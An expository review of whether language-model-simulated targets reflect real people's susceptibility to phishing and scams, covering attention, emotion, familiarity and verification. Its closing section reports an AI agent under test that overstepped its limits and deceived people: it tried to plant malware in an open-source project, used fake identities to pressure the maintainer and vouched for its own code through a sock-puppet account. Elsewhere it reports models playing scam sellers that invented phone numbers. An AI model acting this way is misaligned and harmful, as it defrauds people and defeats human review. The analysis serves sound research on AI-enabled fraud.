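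An attention rate of 40% is close to the 35% of phishing emails that employees opened in Hydari and colleagues' data. The comparison is rough, because only some campaigns tracked opening and a person can open an email without taking it in. Across all the campaigns, employees clicked on 12.5% of the emails and reported 5.6%, so in more than four out of five cases they did neither. This was by far the most common outcome, but a simulated target that has to reply can't produce it.

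Studies with volunteers can force attention too. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* had to choose between opening the link, investigating, deleting the message and reporting it, with no option to ignore it. The WhatsApp study in which an AI agent tried to build trust required participants to chat every day. Both designs suit the aims of their studies, but neither allows the target to be too busy to respond.

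### Which attacks gain from haste and which lose

Haste favours attacks that get attention anyway and need only one quick action. Examples are a request to approve an invoice, a shared document or a password reset, sent to someone who handles several of these a day. The recipient opens the message because it looks like work, and habit does much of the rest. If 90% of busy recipients attend to such a request, the illustrative success rate is 25%, and the simulation underrates the attack:

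| Illustrative case | Attend | Miss the deception, if they attend | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated target with nothing else to do | 100% | 16% | 16% |
| Busy person, message unrelated to their work | 40% | 27% | 11% |
| Busy person, short request that fits their routine | 90% | 27% | 25% |

The table assumes that the simulated target is as good at detecting deception as an unhurried person. If the model is more suspicious than people are, the simulation would underestimate the routine request's success rate by even more, and if it is too cooperative, the simulation might overestimate all three rates.

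The attacker can also create the hurry. In *Testing individual differences in phishing vulnerability*, urgent wording made people think more about the message, but this may have drawn their attention away from the signs of fraud. *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility* describes an earlier experiment in which time limits in fraudulent messages made students more likely to respond. So urgent wording may help an attack even when the target has time. A simulation can include this wording, but it omits the other work waiting for the target, which makes a quick answer tempting.

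Attacks that need sustained attention work less well on busy or hurried people. In a long conversation with a fake recruiter or investment adviser, the target has to keep finding time to reply. Suppose a busy person answers each message with a probability of 80%. After five messages, 33% of targets would still be replying, and after ten, 11%. The real decline is probably less steep, because people who answer the first few messages tend to be more interested. A simulation that requires the target to reply ten times leaves out this decline, so it overestimates how well these attacks work on busy people.

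A busy target may also come back to the message later. Two of Zhuo and colleagues' participants said they would have returned to some emails if they had had time. One participant who finished the low-workload session a few minutes early did go back to the less relevant emails and clicked on the links in the phishing ones.

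## Can a model stand in for a frightened, lonely or excited person?

Language models can describe fear well, but in recent tests their decisions did not change the way frightened people's do. One model exaggerated the emotion when the prompt named it, while several models made much the same choices as they had without it when the prompt only implied it.

An attacker can produce fear, excitement or shame within a single call, and these passing states affect how a person judges a request when it arrives. Loneliness, grief and illness usually begin before the attacker makes contact and may last for years. They affect who answers and what the person hopes to get from the conversation.

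### What arousal does to judgment

Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, groups strong emotions with hunger, pain and craving as visceral factors, which feel good or bad in themselves and change how much a person wants particular things. He argues that as a visceral factor intensifies, the value a person's behaviour places on an immediately available option moves further from the value they consider to be in their own interest. When the option lies in the future, there is almost no gap between the two. Someone terrified of arrest may therefore pay far more for immediate relief than they would think sensible when calm.

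People also predict this effect badly. Loewenstein cites a study in which most pregnant women said they wanted to avoid anaesthesia during childbirth, but most of them changed their minds once labour began. Even women who had given birth before reversed their decision. He argues that people underestimate how strongly fear or craving drives others, too. Psychologists call this the hot–cold empathy gap.

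A language model playing a frightened target might resist manipulation better than a real person would. It learns how frightened people behave from text, much of it written by calm people who may have underestimated the effect of fear. The training text also includes victims' accounts of what they did, which could partly correct this error. Evaluators who read transcripts have the same problem, because they are calm when they judge whether a target's reaction is realistic.

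Arousal also narrows attention. Langenderfer and Shimp (2001), in *Consumer vulnerability to scams, swindles, and fraud*, proposed that arousal draws people's attention towards the promised reward and away from signs of deception. Loewenstein describes a similar narrowing towards whatever would relieve the feeling, and towards the present rather than the future. This would apply to threats as well as rewards. A simulated target, by contrast, receives the whole conversation at every turn, including any suspicious detail from the beginning.

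### An experiment with induced arousal

Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, tested the effect of arousal on 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40. Participants played a computer game in which they pressed a key quickly to win money or avoid losing it. To excite one group, the researchers rigged some rounds so that participants lost a large amount early and then gradually won, with sounds such as clapping. To create negative arousal in a second group, they rigged rounds so that participants won early and then gradually lost, with booing and buzzers. A third group won or lost very little and heard no sounds.

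After each of the game's eight blocks, participants spent 30 seconds looking at an advertisement that US regulators had classed as misleading. They then rated how much they believed one of its claims and how likely they would be to buy the product if cost didn't matter, both on seven-point scales.

Positive arousal raised the intention to buy by 0.49 points and negative arousal by 0.50, but neither significantly changed belief in the advertisement. An evaluation that grades whether a simulated target seems to believe the attacker, as Kumarage and colleagues' middle grade does, could miss this effect of arousal on willingness to buy.

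These results come from 139 of the 231 participants. About 45% of those in the two high-arousal conditions did not become aroused enough to be included, and the effect was weaker when the researchers included everyone. Kircanski and colleagues take the weaker effect as a sign that arousal itself was responsible. But they kept people who became aroused from two groups and people who stayed calm from the third, so they may partly have been comparing excitable people with placid ones. They found no baseline differences between the people they kept and those they left out, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

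Stanford News' *Financial fraud targeting older adults often involves appeals to emotions*, an earlier account of the experiment, described an effect of arousal in older adults only. In the published paper, the effect was significant among older adults but did not differ significantly between the age groups, so the study doesn't show that arousal increases vulnerability more in older people than in younger ones.

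The experiment also differs from a scam in that nobody bought anything, and the arousal came from a game rather than from the advertisement. The researchers did not ask which emotions people felt and suggest that the losing condition may have caused anger, so the experiment is weak evidence about fear.

A newer study, *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud*, gives the emotional explanation little support. It combined victims' accounts with questionnaires from a mostly female group of university students. Gullibility and a weaker inclination to seek the truth were consistently associated with having been a victim. Difficulty regulating emotions did not reliably predict it after adjustment for other factors. However, the questionnaires measured general tendencies after the fraud, and someone who normally controls their emotions well can still panic during a call.

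### Loneliness and other lasting conditions

Stressful periods in life are associated with losing money to scams. *A MOMENT'S NOTICE* (Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues, 2022) reports on a national survey that screened more than 9,000 adults for AARP, a US organisation for older people. Victims averaged 4.0 stressful life events, compared with 1.9 for other respondents. They had also encountered 58% more scams, so some may have lost money simply because they had more chances to. Victims might also remember more of their troubles when looking back for an explanation.

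The evidence on loneliness itself is thinner. *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately* (2026) analysed online posts by people seeking help with 12 types of scam and identified five emotional motivations that scammers exploit: fear, guilt and goodness, trust, hope, and belonging. Belonging, the closest of these to loneliness, was a main motivation in some types of scam and influenced engagement in the others. In one post about a demand for a nonexistent debt, the writer blamed the scammer for "manipulating your fear and isolation". Posts like these show how people explain what happened, but without a comparison group of lonely people who ignored the same scam, they can't show how much loneliness raises the risk.

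If loneliness does raise the risk of falling for social engineering, it probably does so partly by making people pay more attention to strangers. A lonely person may answer a stranger whom others would ignore, and keep the conversation going because it is pleasant. A simulated target always answers, so it already behaves like a lonely person in this respect. Adding "you are lonely" to its persona prompt can't make it more likely to reply, so a comparison of lonely and sociable personas would miss that part of the difference. It would also miss any attachment that takes weeks to develop.

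### What "you are frightened" does to a model

Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues distinguish anticipated emotions, which people expect to feel later, from anticipatory emotions, which they feel now in response to a risk. A persona prompt can supply an anticipated emotion as a reason to act, for example that the character would never forgive herself for ignoring a relative in trouble, but it can only describe an anticipatory emotion.

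*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) separates emotion prompting, which puts a label or description in the instructions, from emotion steering, which changes the model's internal activations as it processes text. Persona prompts use emotion prompting, the less direct method.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, compared the two methods, mainly on a small model called Qwen3-4B. In one task, the model chose between a certain sum S and a probability p of winning a larger sum G. The gamble's advantage in expected value is:

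ΔEV = pG − S

For a certain $5 against a 10% chance of $100, this is 0.1 × 100 − 5 = $5 in favour of gambling. The researchers then fitted the model's choices to this curve:

P(gamble) = σ(τΔEV + b)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, τ is sensitivity to the payoff and b is a general inclination to gamble. With no emotion induced, the model gambled almost exactly when ΔEV was positive. A prompt for even mild fear made it stop gambling entirely, and a prompt for anger made it gamble even when the odds were against it. Fear generally makes people more cautious and anger makes them bolder, so the prompts shifted the model's choices in the right direction, but too far. Steering produced smaller, less reliable shifts that still depended on the payoff, which is closer to how people behave.

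The effects were not always in the right direction, either. Other research has found that sadness makes people less averse to gambles with unknown odds. Prompting the model to be sad made it slightly more averse to them, while steering made it less averse, as sadness does in people.

Tak and colleagues describe the prompted model as thinking about emotion rather than thinking emotionally. In their illustration, the model works out that gambling is the better choice but declines because the user wants it to show fear, so it is following an instruction with its judgment unimpaired.

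*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found almost no effect with a subtler prompt. Ho and colleagues asked four small open models to imagine and write a scene that would evoke an emotion without naming it. The models then made 100 choices in the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game with four decks. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money overall because of large penalties, and the other two pay $50 a draw and make money overall. In an earlier human study they cite, happy people improved quickly at the start by following their instincts, while sad people improved more gradually.

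On average, induced emotion did not significantly change the models' choices, even though the models could recognise the emotions. In a preliminary test, they had rated their own scenes for pleasantness and arousal roughly as people would. Anger did make some models less sensitive to penalties or quicker to settle on a few decks.

Both studies tested versions of Qwen3-4B, so the explicit wording may have produced the extreme behaviour. However, the tasks also differed, and neither study tested a large commercial model or a scam.

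In a scam, a cautious model might either pay or refuse, depending on whether it believes the scammer. A fear prompt could make it pay every time if it accepts the story about an arrest warrant, because paying then looks safe, or refuse every time if it suspects fraud, because refusing looks safe. The prompt might therefore exaggerate whatever the model already believed.

### Pressure on a target that feels none

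*Game of Phones* (Basta, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) simulates 300 phone scams in which the attacker poses as an official from a financial institution and tries to get payment card details. The target plays a naive victim but is instructed to waste the caller's time and make up plausible details. At every turn, each side chooses one of ten tactics, using its scores from the current game and the 20 before it.

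The researchers warn that tactics that succeed in the simulation would probably fail against real victims, who "react to psychological pressure rather than strategic payoff optimization". They did not test this claim, which they offer as a reason the work would be hard to misuse. But the attackers' choices are consistent with pressure having little effect in such a simulation. Emotional manipulation accounted for 2.7% of the tactics GPT-4 used as the attacker, 0.7% of Mixtral's and none of DeepSeek's. Reassurance accounted for 22%, 60% and 64% respectively.

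An attacker has no reason to learn how to frighten people if its target can't be frightened. The models may also have avoided emotional manipulation because of their safety training, so the figures don't prove that the target was the cause. If it was, an attacker model that practises on simulated targets could neglect some tactics that work on people, and evaluators could then underestimate how dangerous it could be.

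### When emotion makes people leave

Emotion sometimes works against the attacker. Loewenstein notes that fear makes withdrawal more attractive, and that extreme fear can cause panic or leave a person unable to act. An angry target may shout at the caller and hang up. In *ImmuniFraug* (2026), undergraduates practised against a simulated scammer and described feeling pressured and isolated, but one said, "In real life, I'd just hang up the phone."

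A threat could raise compliance from 10% to 25% among people who stay on the line and still lower the overall success rate, if frightened people are less than 40% as likely as calm people to stay. A simulation that keeps every target in the conversation would measure the rise in compliance but miss the people who would have hung up. *Game of Phones* instructs the target not to suggest ending or postponing the call, and lets only the attacker hang up. Simulated customers express less anger than real ones, so a model might stay polite even if it were free to leave.

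This matters less for family-emergency calls, in which the caller claims that a relative is hurt or in trouble. Hanging up doesn't relieve the fear, because the relative might still be in danger. *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation* provides the closest human evidence. It had people judge emotional pleas, some of them from lying murderers. Younger and older adults gave the deceptive pleaders similar amounts, about $31. Older adults were more inclined to believe the pleas, which was associated with larger donations, but age had no direct effect on donations. A plea about one's own grandchild would presumably be more powerful. A simulation whose target reasons calmly about the story is therefore likely to underestimate how well this attack works, unless the target is too cooperative for other reasons.

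The direction of the bias is less certain for threats of arrest. A frightened person may obey, freeze or hang up, and someone who has heard of the scam may only get angry. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, a systematic review, reports that official names and logos increase older people's trust and make them more likely to comply. A model can also recognise an official title, but it has no fear of prison to add to the title's effect.

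Extortion works differently because the threat may be real. If a criminal has someone's private images, that person can know the demand is a crime and still pay out of shame. Counting an attack as failed when the target recognizes the crime makes sense for a fake customer-service call, but it would underestimate how often extortion succeeds. None of the experiments above induced shame, so they give no estimate of the size of this error.

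### What a voice adds

A caller can cry, shout or whisper, and cloning software can imitate the voice of someone the target knows. A call also leaves little time to think, whereas the target can put a message aside and reread it later. Basta and colleagues cite evidence that human scammers tolerate pauses of three to five seconds. In Loewenstein's account, high-pressure sellers and con men insist on immediate action because strong emotions fade.

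The calls in *Game of Phones* are exchanges of text, and the model playing the target can't be rushed and can't calm down. *SCRIPTMIND* came closer to a real call by having participants listen and respond in real time to a simulated caller from a prosecutor's office. The experiment had no written version for comparison, so it can't show how much of their reaction was due to the voice.

Text simulations probably underrate attacks that rely on a distressed or familiar voice. But a voice can also give an impostor away, for example when a supposed grandson sounds wrong or pauses too long before answering a simple question.

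## What does a shared history with the sender change?

A shared history with the sender makes people more likely to trust a message, but it also gives them knowledge that can expose a false one. A simulated target lacks both the trust and the knowledge, so a simulation tends to underrate attacks that seem to come from friends and colleagues, and to overrate attacks that make false claims about the target's life.

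### What a friend's name is worth

*Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment at Indiana University that measured how much a friend's name helps an attacker. The researchers collected friendships that students aged 18 to 24 had made public on social network sites, then sent some of these students an email that appeared to come from a friend. A control group received the same message from an invented person with a university address. The message linked to a site outside the university's domain that asked for the student's university password. The students didn't know about the experiment, and the researchers checked the passwords without storing them.

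Of the 487 students whose email appeared to come from a friend, 349 (72%) entered a valid password, compared with 15 of the 94 in the control group (16%). Since only the sender differed, the gap of 56 percentage points is good evidence that a familiar name matters, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from trust. Nobody had to open the email, so at least 72% of the first group must have read it, and the friend's name may have worked partly by getting them to do so. A simulation in which the target has to answer every message would leave out any such effect, even if the target trusted its friends exactly as people do.

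The researchers chose students who had published a lot about themselves, so the sample was not typical. The control group's sender had a university address and so wasn't a complete outsider, which Jagatic and colleagues suggest may have raised the 16%. They also cite a test at the West Point military academy in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link about their grades in a message from a fictitious colonel. Following a link is a smaller step than entering a password, but the result suggests that rank and a plausible subject can be very effective even when the recipient doesn't know the sender.

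In a third version of the Indiana experiment, a coding error meant that 260 students received a message that was addressed to someone else and appeared to have originated with the recipient. They had good reason to find this odd, but 139 (53%) still entered their passwords. This version differed from the others in several ways, so the drop from 72% doesn't measure how much the oddity protected people. It does show that people can have the knowledge to reject a message and not use it.

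### Phishing from a colleague's real account

An attacker who takes over a real account benefits from people's trust in its owner without forging an address. In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) studied 113 million emails from employees of 92 organisations and found that 154 hijacked accounts at 33 of the organisations had sent phishing emails.

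At least 17 of the 154 attackers (11%) took over another account at the same organisation, for a total of 23 new accounts. The median was one new account for every 542 colleagues targeted, presumably counting only the successful attackers, because most had no known success. The most efficient attacker gained one for every 26. Across all the attackers, 41,740 colleagues received phishing emails, or about 1,800 for each new account.

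These rates are far below the 72% at Indiana, partly because the two studies count success differently. Ho and colleagues counted a success only when the newly captured account sent related phishing emails of its own, so they missed people who gave away a password that the attacker never used in this way.

Many of the recipients also had little history with the account's owner. Sixty-three of the attackers wrote to a wide range of people with no apparent close tie to the owner, and 39 wrote to colleagues across the organisation. Only 44 appeared to target the owner's contacts, writing to at least a third of the people the owner had recently emailed. Most messages were generic notices about a shared document or an account problem, and only 7% of the 180 incidents used content specific to the recipient or organisation. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often people would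 comply with a specific request from a colleague they know well.

A hijacked account also removes clues that might expose an impostor. The address is genuine, and most of the attackers wrote during the owner's usual working hours. Recipients who replied to ask whether the email was real could get their answer from the attacker. Of the 107 attackers who received at least one reply, 27 wrote back with reassurance.

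Ho and colleagues point out that attackers could make these messages more convincing by drawing on the owner's past emails. In 2018, when the attacks took place, this would have taken a lot of work for each recipient. A language model can now do much of that work quickly, so the 7% figure may be a poor guide to current attacks.

### How people notice that a message does not fit

People often first sense that a message is wrong because of what they know about their own affairs. Wash (2020), in *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, interviewed 21 IT experts about phishing emails they had caught in their own inboxes. The experts began by reading the email like any other, and noticed small things that were off as they tried to work out how it related to the rest of their lives. Eventually something made them consider that it might be phishing, usually a link asking them to act. They looked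 for technical evidence only after that, and once they found it, they deleted or reported the email.

Experts therefore used their technical skills only after they had become suspicious for more ordinary reasons. The interviews covered only successful detections, so they can't show how often experts miss the discrepancies or explain them away.

People without technical training also have this kind of knowledge. Wash, Nthala and Rader (2021), in *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection*, asked 297 such people in the US about a suspicious email they had received. Respondents often knew whether they had been expecting a message, and what messages of that kind usually look like and ask for. A spam filter or an outside expert lacks this information. But the survey excluded 315 otherwise eligible people who didn't report remembering any suspicious email, and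 some of them may have received one without noticing.

Past dealings can also make a false message easier to believe. Wash and colleagues describe an earlier role-playing study in which participants reasoned that it is normal to hear from companies they do business with. This reasoning did not help them detect well-made phishing emails.

A fraud at MacEwan University shows how an existing relationship can both help a fraud succeed and expose it. Wash recounts in *You know how to identify phishing emails* that an employee received an email in 2017 from someone posing as a construction contractor and asking to change the account for its payments. Almost $12 million went to criminals. The university really did owe the contractor money, which presumably made the request seem routine. The university discovered the fraud a week later, when the real contractor called to ask about the payment.

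NIST's Phish Scale rates how hard a phishing email is for people to detect. It combines the number of visible warning signs with premise alignment, which is how well the pretext fits the recipient's work. A phishing email about an unpaid invoice would be harder for an accounts employee to detect than for a laboratory technician, because it fits the accounts employee's work better. Similarly, in the workload experiment by Zhuo and colleagues, emails that seemed relevant to the participants' task attracted most of the clicks.

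### When workplace details help and when they hurt

The Brigham Young University study *Engineered Persuasion* tested what happens when an attacker knows more about the recipient's work. Its 180 participants, all working adults in the US, gave their name, employer, job title and responsibilities, along with a coworker's first name and a short description of a project they shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight emails for each participant, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants rated how convincing each email was on a scale from 0 to 100 and chose what they would do with it. The study collected 1,436 valid ratings.

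| Level | Details available to GPT-4o | Average convincingness | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Level 1, plus name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Level 3, plus a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

When the researchers fitted a steady trend across the four levels, convincingness rose by 2.40 points per level. The odds of choosing to open the link (the probability of opening it divided by the probability of not opening it) rose by 28% per level. The steady trend is a simplification, though. In separate comparisons with Level 1, the increase in how often people said they would click was clear only at Level 4, which added the coworker and the project.

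GPT-4o never posed as the coworker. In 300 of the 358 emails at Level 4, another named person mentioned the coworker, and participants said they would open the link in 47.3% of these. They said so for only about 12 of the other 58 (21%), as calculated from the published percentages. This suggests that an email's persuasiveness depended on how the information was used as well as how much there was. The evidence is weak because GPT-4o chose which kind of sender to use and the researchers classified the senders afterwards.

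The rise of 11 percentage points from Level 1 to Level 4 is much smaller than the 56-point effect of a friend's name at Indiana. Mentioning a coworker is probably less effective than appearing to be one. The participants also knew that every email was simulated phishing, so they were unlikely to trust even a convincing one. But they had full knowledge of their own jobs. The study is therefore better evidence of how people use that knowledge than of how much they trust a familiar sender.

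In their written explanations, participants cited the personal details 220 times as a reason to believe an email and 109 times as a reason to doubt it. Details that matched their routine work made an email more believable, while wrong or vague ones raised suspicion. When an email asked one person to bring lesson plans, the person replied, "I don't do lesson plans". The participants had supplied the basic facts themselves, so GPT-4o probably introduced errors like this one when it added details.

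Participants also knew how people at their workplace communicate. One found a casual email convincing because it matched the tone of the office, while others thought a greeting was too formal or too friendly. Email often seemed like the wrong channel. Of the 62 comments on the channel, 58 were negative, including one from a participant who would normally look for a shared document in Microsoft Teams.

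More detail also changed what people would do with emails they didn't intend to open. Between Level 1 and Level 4, the share of these emails that participants would report fell from 37% to 28%, and the share they would simply delete rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave this way at work, a tailored attack that fails may be less likely to alert the organisation.

### A target with no past to contradict the attacker

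A simulated target has only the few facts in its persona prompt, so nothing the attacker says beyond those facts can contradict them. In SE-VSim, the attacker's side even makes up the target's employer and background. A real person would immediately notice if a recruiter praised their work at a company where they had never worked, but the simulated target has no other employer to compare it with.

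The missing knowledge matters more when AI writes the messages, because models invent many details. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) compared AI-written emails with the social media profiles they were based on. The profiles contained about eight or nine distinct named entities, such as people, places and organisations. The emails contained between 17 and 50, most of them fabricated, and included only one or two details specific to the user from the profiles.

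Each invented detail is a chance for a real person to notice a mistake. If a message contains n details that the recipient could check against memory, and each has an independent probability q of giving the attacker away, then:

P(at least one gives the attacker away) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a real recipient had a 5% chance (q) of spotting each false detail, a figure chosen only for illustration, ten such details would expose the attacker 40% of the time and twenty would do so 64% of the time. For a simulated target, q is close to zero for anything the persona prompt doesn't mention. The number of fabricated entities overstates n, the number of details the recipient could recognise as false, because many of them may be organisations or events that the recipient has no reason to know about. Still, an attacker model that invents details freely would be caught more often by real people than by simulated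 ones.

The simulated target may also help the attacker invent a shared past. Suppose the attacker claims that they met at a conference last year. The persona prompt doesn't list everyone the character has met, so the character could confirm or deny the meeting without contradicting the prompt. A model that tends to be cooperative may write that it remembers the meeting and even add a detail, which the attacker can then build on to make the false acquaintance look well established.

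Real people sometimes accept a false shared past too, for example when they are embarrassed to have forgotten someone. But they can search their memory for the meeting, and they may know that they didn't attend a conference that year. None of the simulations described so far measured how often the target accepted a false shared past, so the size of this error is unknown.

A wary model could make the opposite error and treat any claim missing from its prompt as suspicious. It would then resist a false acquaintance but also reject a real colleague who mentioned a past meeting. An evaluator could distinguish the two errors by giving the target a short history and including some senders who refer to it accurately and others who invent events. A target that accepts both has too little knowledge to catch a lie, while one that rejects both is suspicious of everyone.

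Trust is as hard to simulate as fear. A persona prompt can state that the target trusts her manager, but the model then has only a description to act on. A real employee who has answered hundreds of her manager's requests without trouble may answer the next one without thinking. She has also learned from them how he writes and what he normally asks for. The Enron simulation includes some of this history in its past correspondence, but most simulated targets have nothing comparable.

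### Strangers, colleagues and hijacked accounts

The earlier formula for the share of deceptions that a person misses, Φ(c − d′), can show how trust and knowledge work against each other. Trust raises the decision threshold c by some amount t, because people need more evidence before they reject a message from someone they know. Knowledge raises sensitivity d′ by some amount k, because false messages stand out more clearly. The formula becomes:

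Share missed = Φ((c + t) − (d′ + k))

A relationship therefore helps the attacker when t is greater than k and protects the target when t is less than k. The table uses the earlier illustrative values of c = 1.0 and d′ = 2.0, with invented values for t and k. It is based on the assumption that a simulated target has neither trust nor knowledge but otherwise detects deception as well as a person does.

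| Illustrative sender | Trust (t) | Knowledge (k) | Person misses | Simulated target misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger who makes no claims the target can check | 0 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| Stranger who claims a false shared past | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5% | 16% |
| Impersonated colleague | 0.8 | 0.6 | 21% | 16% |
| Hijacked account of a close colleague | 0.8 | 0.1 | 38% | 16% |

When the attacker impersonates a stranger, such as a recruiter or a bank official, the target has no personal history with the sender to base trust on. The simulated target's missing knowledge of their own life should therefore affect the result more than any missing trust, and the simulation should overrate the attack. The error should be largest when the stranger makes specific claims about the target's job, purchases or past, and small when the pretext could apply to almost anyone. A well-known bank or shop is a partial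 exception, since real customers may trust the institution without ever having dealt with the person.

When an attacker impersonates a colleague, the direction of the bias depends on how much the attacker has to write. The Indiana students received a short email with a friend's name on it, and trust appears to have easily outweighed any discrepancies they noticed. Simulation probably underestimates how well such short requests work, especially if they fit the target's routine. A longer conversation gives the impostor more chances to use the wrong tone or get details of a project wrong, and a real colleague would notice mistakes that a simulated target can't. Simulation could therefore overestimate how well long impersonations work.

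Trust should dominate most clearly when the attacker uses a hijacked account to write to people who know its owner well. The address and any earlier messages in the thread are real, so only the request and the writing can seem wrong, and an attacker who has read the mailbox can imitate the writing. Simulation probably underrates this attack more than the other two. But a simulation in which every target has to respond could easily overrate generic notices sent from a hijacked account to a whole organisation. Most recipients barely know the sender and can ignore the email, and Ho and colleagues found very low success rates for such mailings.

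## Can the target check the story with anyone else?

A simulated target usually has nobody to ask, so simulations overstate the success of attacks that a phone call would expose. The error is small when the attack takes only seconds or when the attacker controls whatever the target would check.

### A phone number that nobody could ring

Squire's marketplace study shows the problem, because one of its buyers wanted to be able to reach the seller but had no way to try. Ten models played a seller who offers free patio furniture but asks for a delivery fee in advance, either the full $70 or $35 with the rest on delivery. In the real scam, the furniture never arrives. Each model held 30 conversations with each of four buyer personas, which ranged from credulous to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%). Grok refused every time, and several other models sometimes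 refused or warned the buyer. In the 1,004 conversations where the model went along with the scam, the buyer paid 73% of the time.

The instructions limited both sides to the chat, with no calls, texts, emails or other apps, and included a warning that a promise to call later would only stall the conversation. This rule keeps the two models from waiting for a call that can't happen, but it also removes the buyer's simplest way to check on the seller.

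The guarded buyer doesn't send money to strangers and would rather collect the furniture or pay when it arrives. According to the persona prompt, some sign that the seller can be found would change this buyer's mind, such as a full name, a profile with some history or a phone number to ring. A phone number is useful here because the buyer could ring it, but the channel rule prevents that, so the buyer can only take the number at face value or reject it.

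The guarded buyer paid in 50 of the 236 conversations in which the seller played along. In 24 of those 50, the seller had invented a phone number. Kimi invented one in 16 conversations and DeepSeek in 8, and the buyer paid in all 24. Every invented number was in the fictional 555 range, so a real call would probably have reached nobody.

If n of those 24 buyers had called the number, got no answer and kept their money, the guarded buyer's rate would have been:

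Rate = (50 − n) / 236

The reported rate, with no calls, is 21%. If half of the 24 had called and stopped, the rate would have been 38 out of 236, or 16%. If all 24 had, it would have been 26 out of 236, or 11%.

The effect on individual models is larger. The guarded buyer paid Kimi in 19 of 24 played conversations (79%), DeepSeek in 15 of 29 (52%) and GLM in 12 of 30 (40%). If every buyer with a phone number had called and stopped, and nothing else had changed, Kimi would have dropped to 3 of 24 (about 13%) and DeepSeek to 7 of 29 (24%), and GLM would have ranked first. Squire also rates each model by how many of the four personas pay it in at least 60% of their 30 conversations. Kimi is the only model with the top rating, and the guarded buyer paid it only one more time than the threshold requires. It would have lost that rating if two of the buyers who paid had called and stopped instead.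 A missing verification channel can change which attacker model looks most dangerous, even when every model faces the same restriction.

Losing all 24 payments would lower the overall figure only from 61% to 59%. The other three personas made 687 of the 737 payments, and a phone number mattered much less to them. The cautious buyer would also have accepted a number or a quick call, but almost always paid after the seller offered to take half the fee up front.

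A real fraudster might supply a working number and answer it, which could reassure the buyer and keep the rate at 21% or even raise it. The guarded buyer walked away from 74 conversations, including 43 with Nemotron and Qwen as sellers, which mostly held to their terms and let the buyer go. A fraudster with a phone might have persuaded some of those buyers. In another 112 conversations, the seller agreed to take no payment until the furniture arrived, so a fraudster with no furniture would earn nothing.

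Squire warns that the study's rates are not comparable to those of real people. The arithmetic shows how much the simulation's results depend on buyers having no phone, but not how many real buyers would use one to check the story.

### Why the source of a confirmation matters

A confirmation is only useful if a fraudster would find it harder to produce than an honest person would. Probability theory makes this exact. If the odds are the probability that the other person is honest divided by the probability that they are not, then after a confirmation:

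New odds = old odds × P(confirmation | honest) / P(confirmation | fraudulent)

Suppose a buyer thinks a seller is as likely to be honest as not, so the old odds are 1. If 90% of honest sellers give a phone number when asked, and 90% of fraudsters make one up, the fraction is 1 and the buyer has learned nothing from getting a number. The buyer then rings it. If honest sellers answer 80% of the time and fraudsters with invented numbers only 2% of the time, an answer raises the odds to 40 to 1. But if the fraudsters have bought cheap phones and answer as often as honest sellers, the fraction is 1 again.

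The invented numbers in Squire's study should therefore have left the guarded buyer about as doubtful as before. Squire likewise advises people to treat any name or number given in a chat as unverified. It is much harder for an attacker to answer a call to a number from an independent source, such as the back of the customer's bank card.

An impersonation attempt at Ferrari in July 2024 failed because the target asked a question the caller couldn't answer. Lepido (2024), in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*, reported that an executive received WhatsApp messages that appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The messages came from an unfamiliar number and mentioned a large acquisition. In a phone call that followed, the caller convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent, said he was using a different number because the deal was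 confidential, and asked for a currency-hedge transaction.

The executive was already growing suspicious and had noticed a slightly mechanical tone in the voice. He said he needed to identify the caller and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The call ended abruptly. Unnamed people familiar with the episode gave this account, and Ferrari declined to comment.

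The executive could check the caller's answer without a second telephone, by comparing it with his own memory of an earlier conversation. A simulated target could ask the same question but couldn't judge the answer unless its persona prompt included the correct one.

A Hong Kong company, generally identified as the engineering firm Arup, had lost HK$200 million (about $26 million) earlier that year. Lepido describes how fraudsters used a video call with fabricated images of the chief financial officer and other people to persuade the victim to transfer the money. A meeting with several familiar colleagues would normally be a good way to confirm an unusual payment, since an impostor would once have struggled to fake even one of them. Here the fraudsters staged the meeting, so it gave the victim no independent confirmation. Calling the chief financial officer's usual number might have exposed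 the fraud.

### A software maintainer and a false second opinion

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive a real software developer during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents were supposed to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations.

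In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. The agent used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which outside contributions to accept, but the maintainer refused to approve the code.

A third person had joined the discussion. AISI did not name him, but Reuters (2026) identified him as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas. He had found the contribution while looking for projects to help with and posted a public warning that it contained hidden malware. The agent replied that the code was harmless. It then opened another account in the name of a German engineer and used it to agree that the code was clean and urge the maintainer to accept it.

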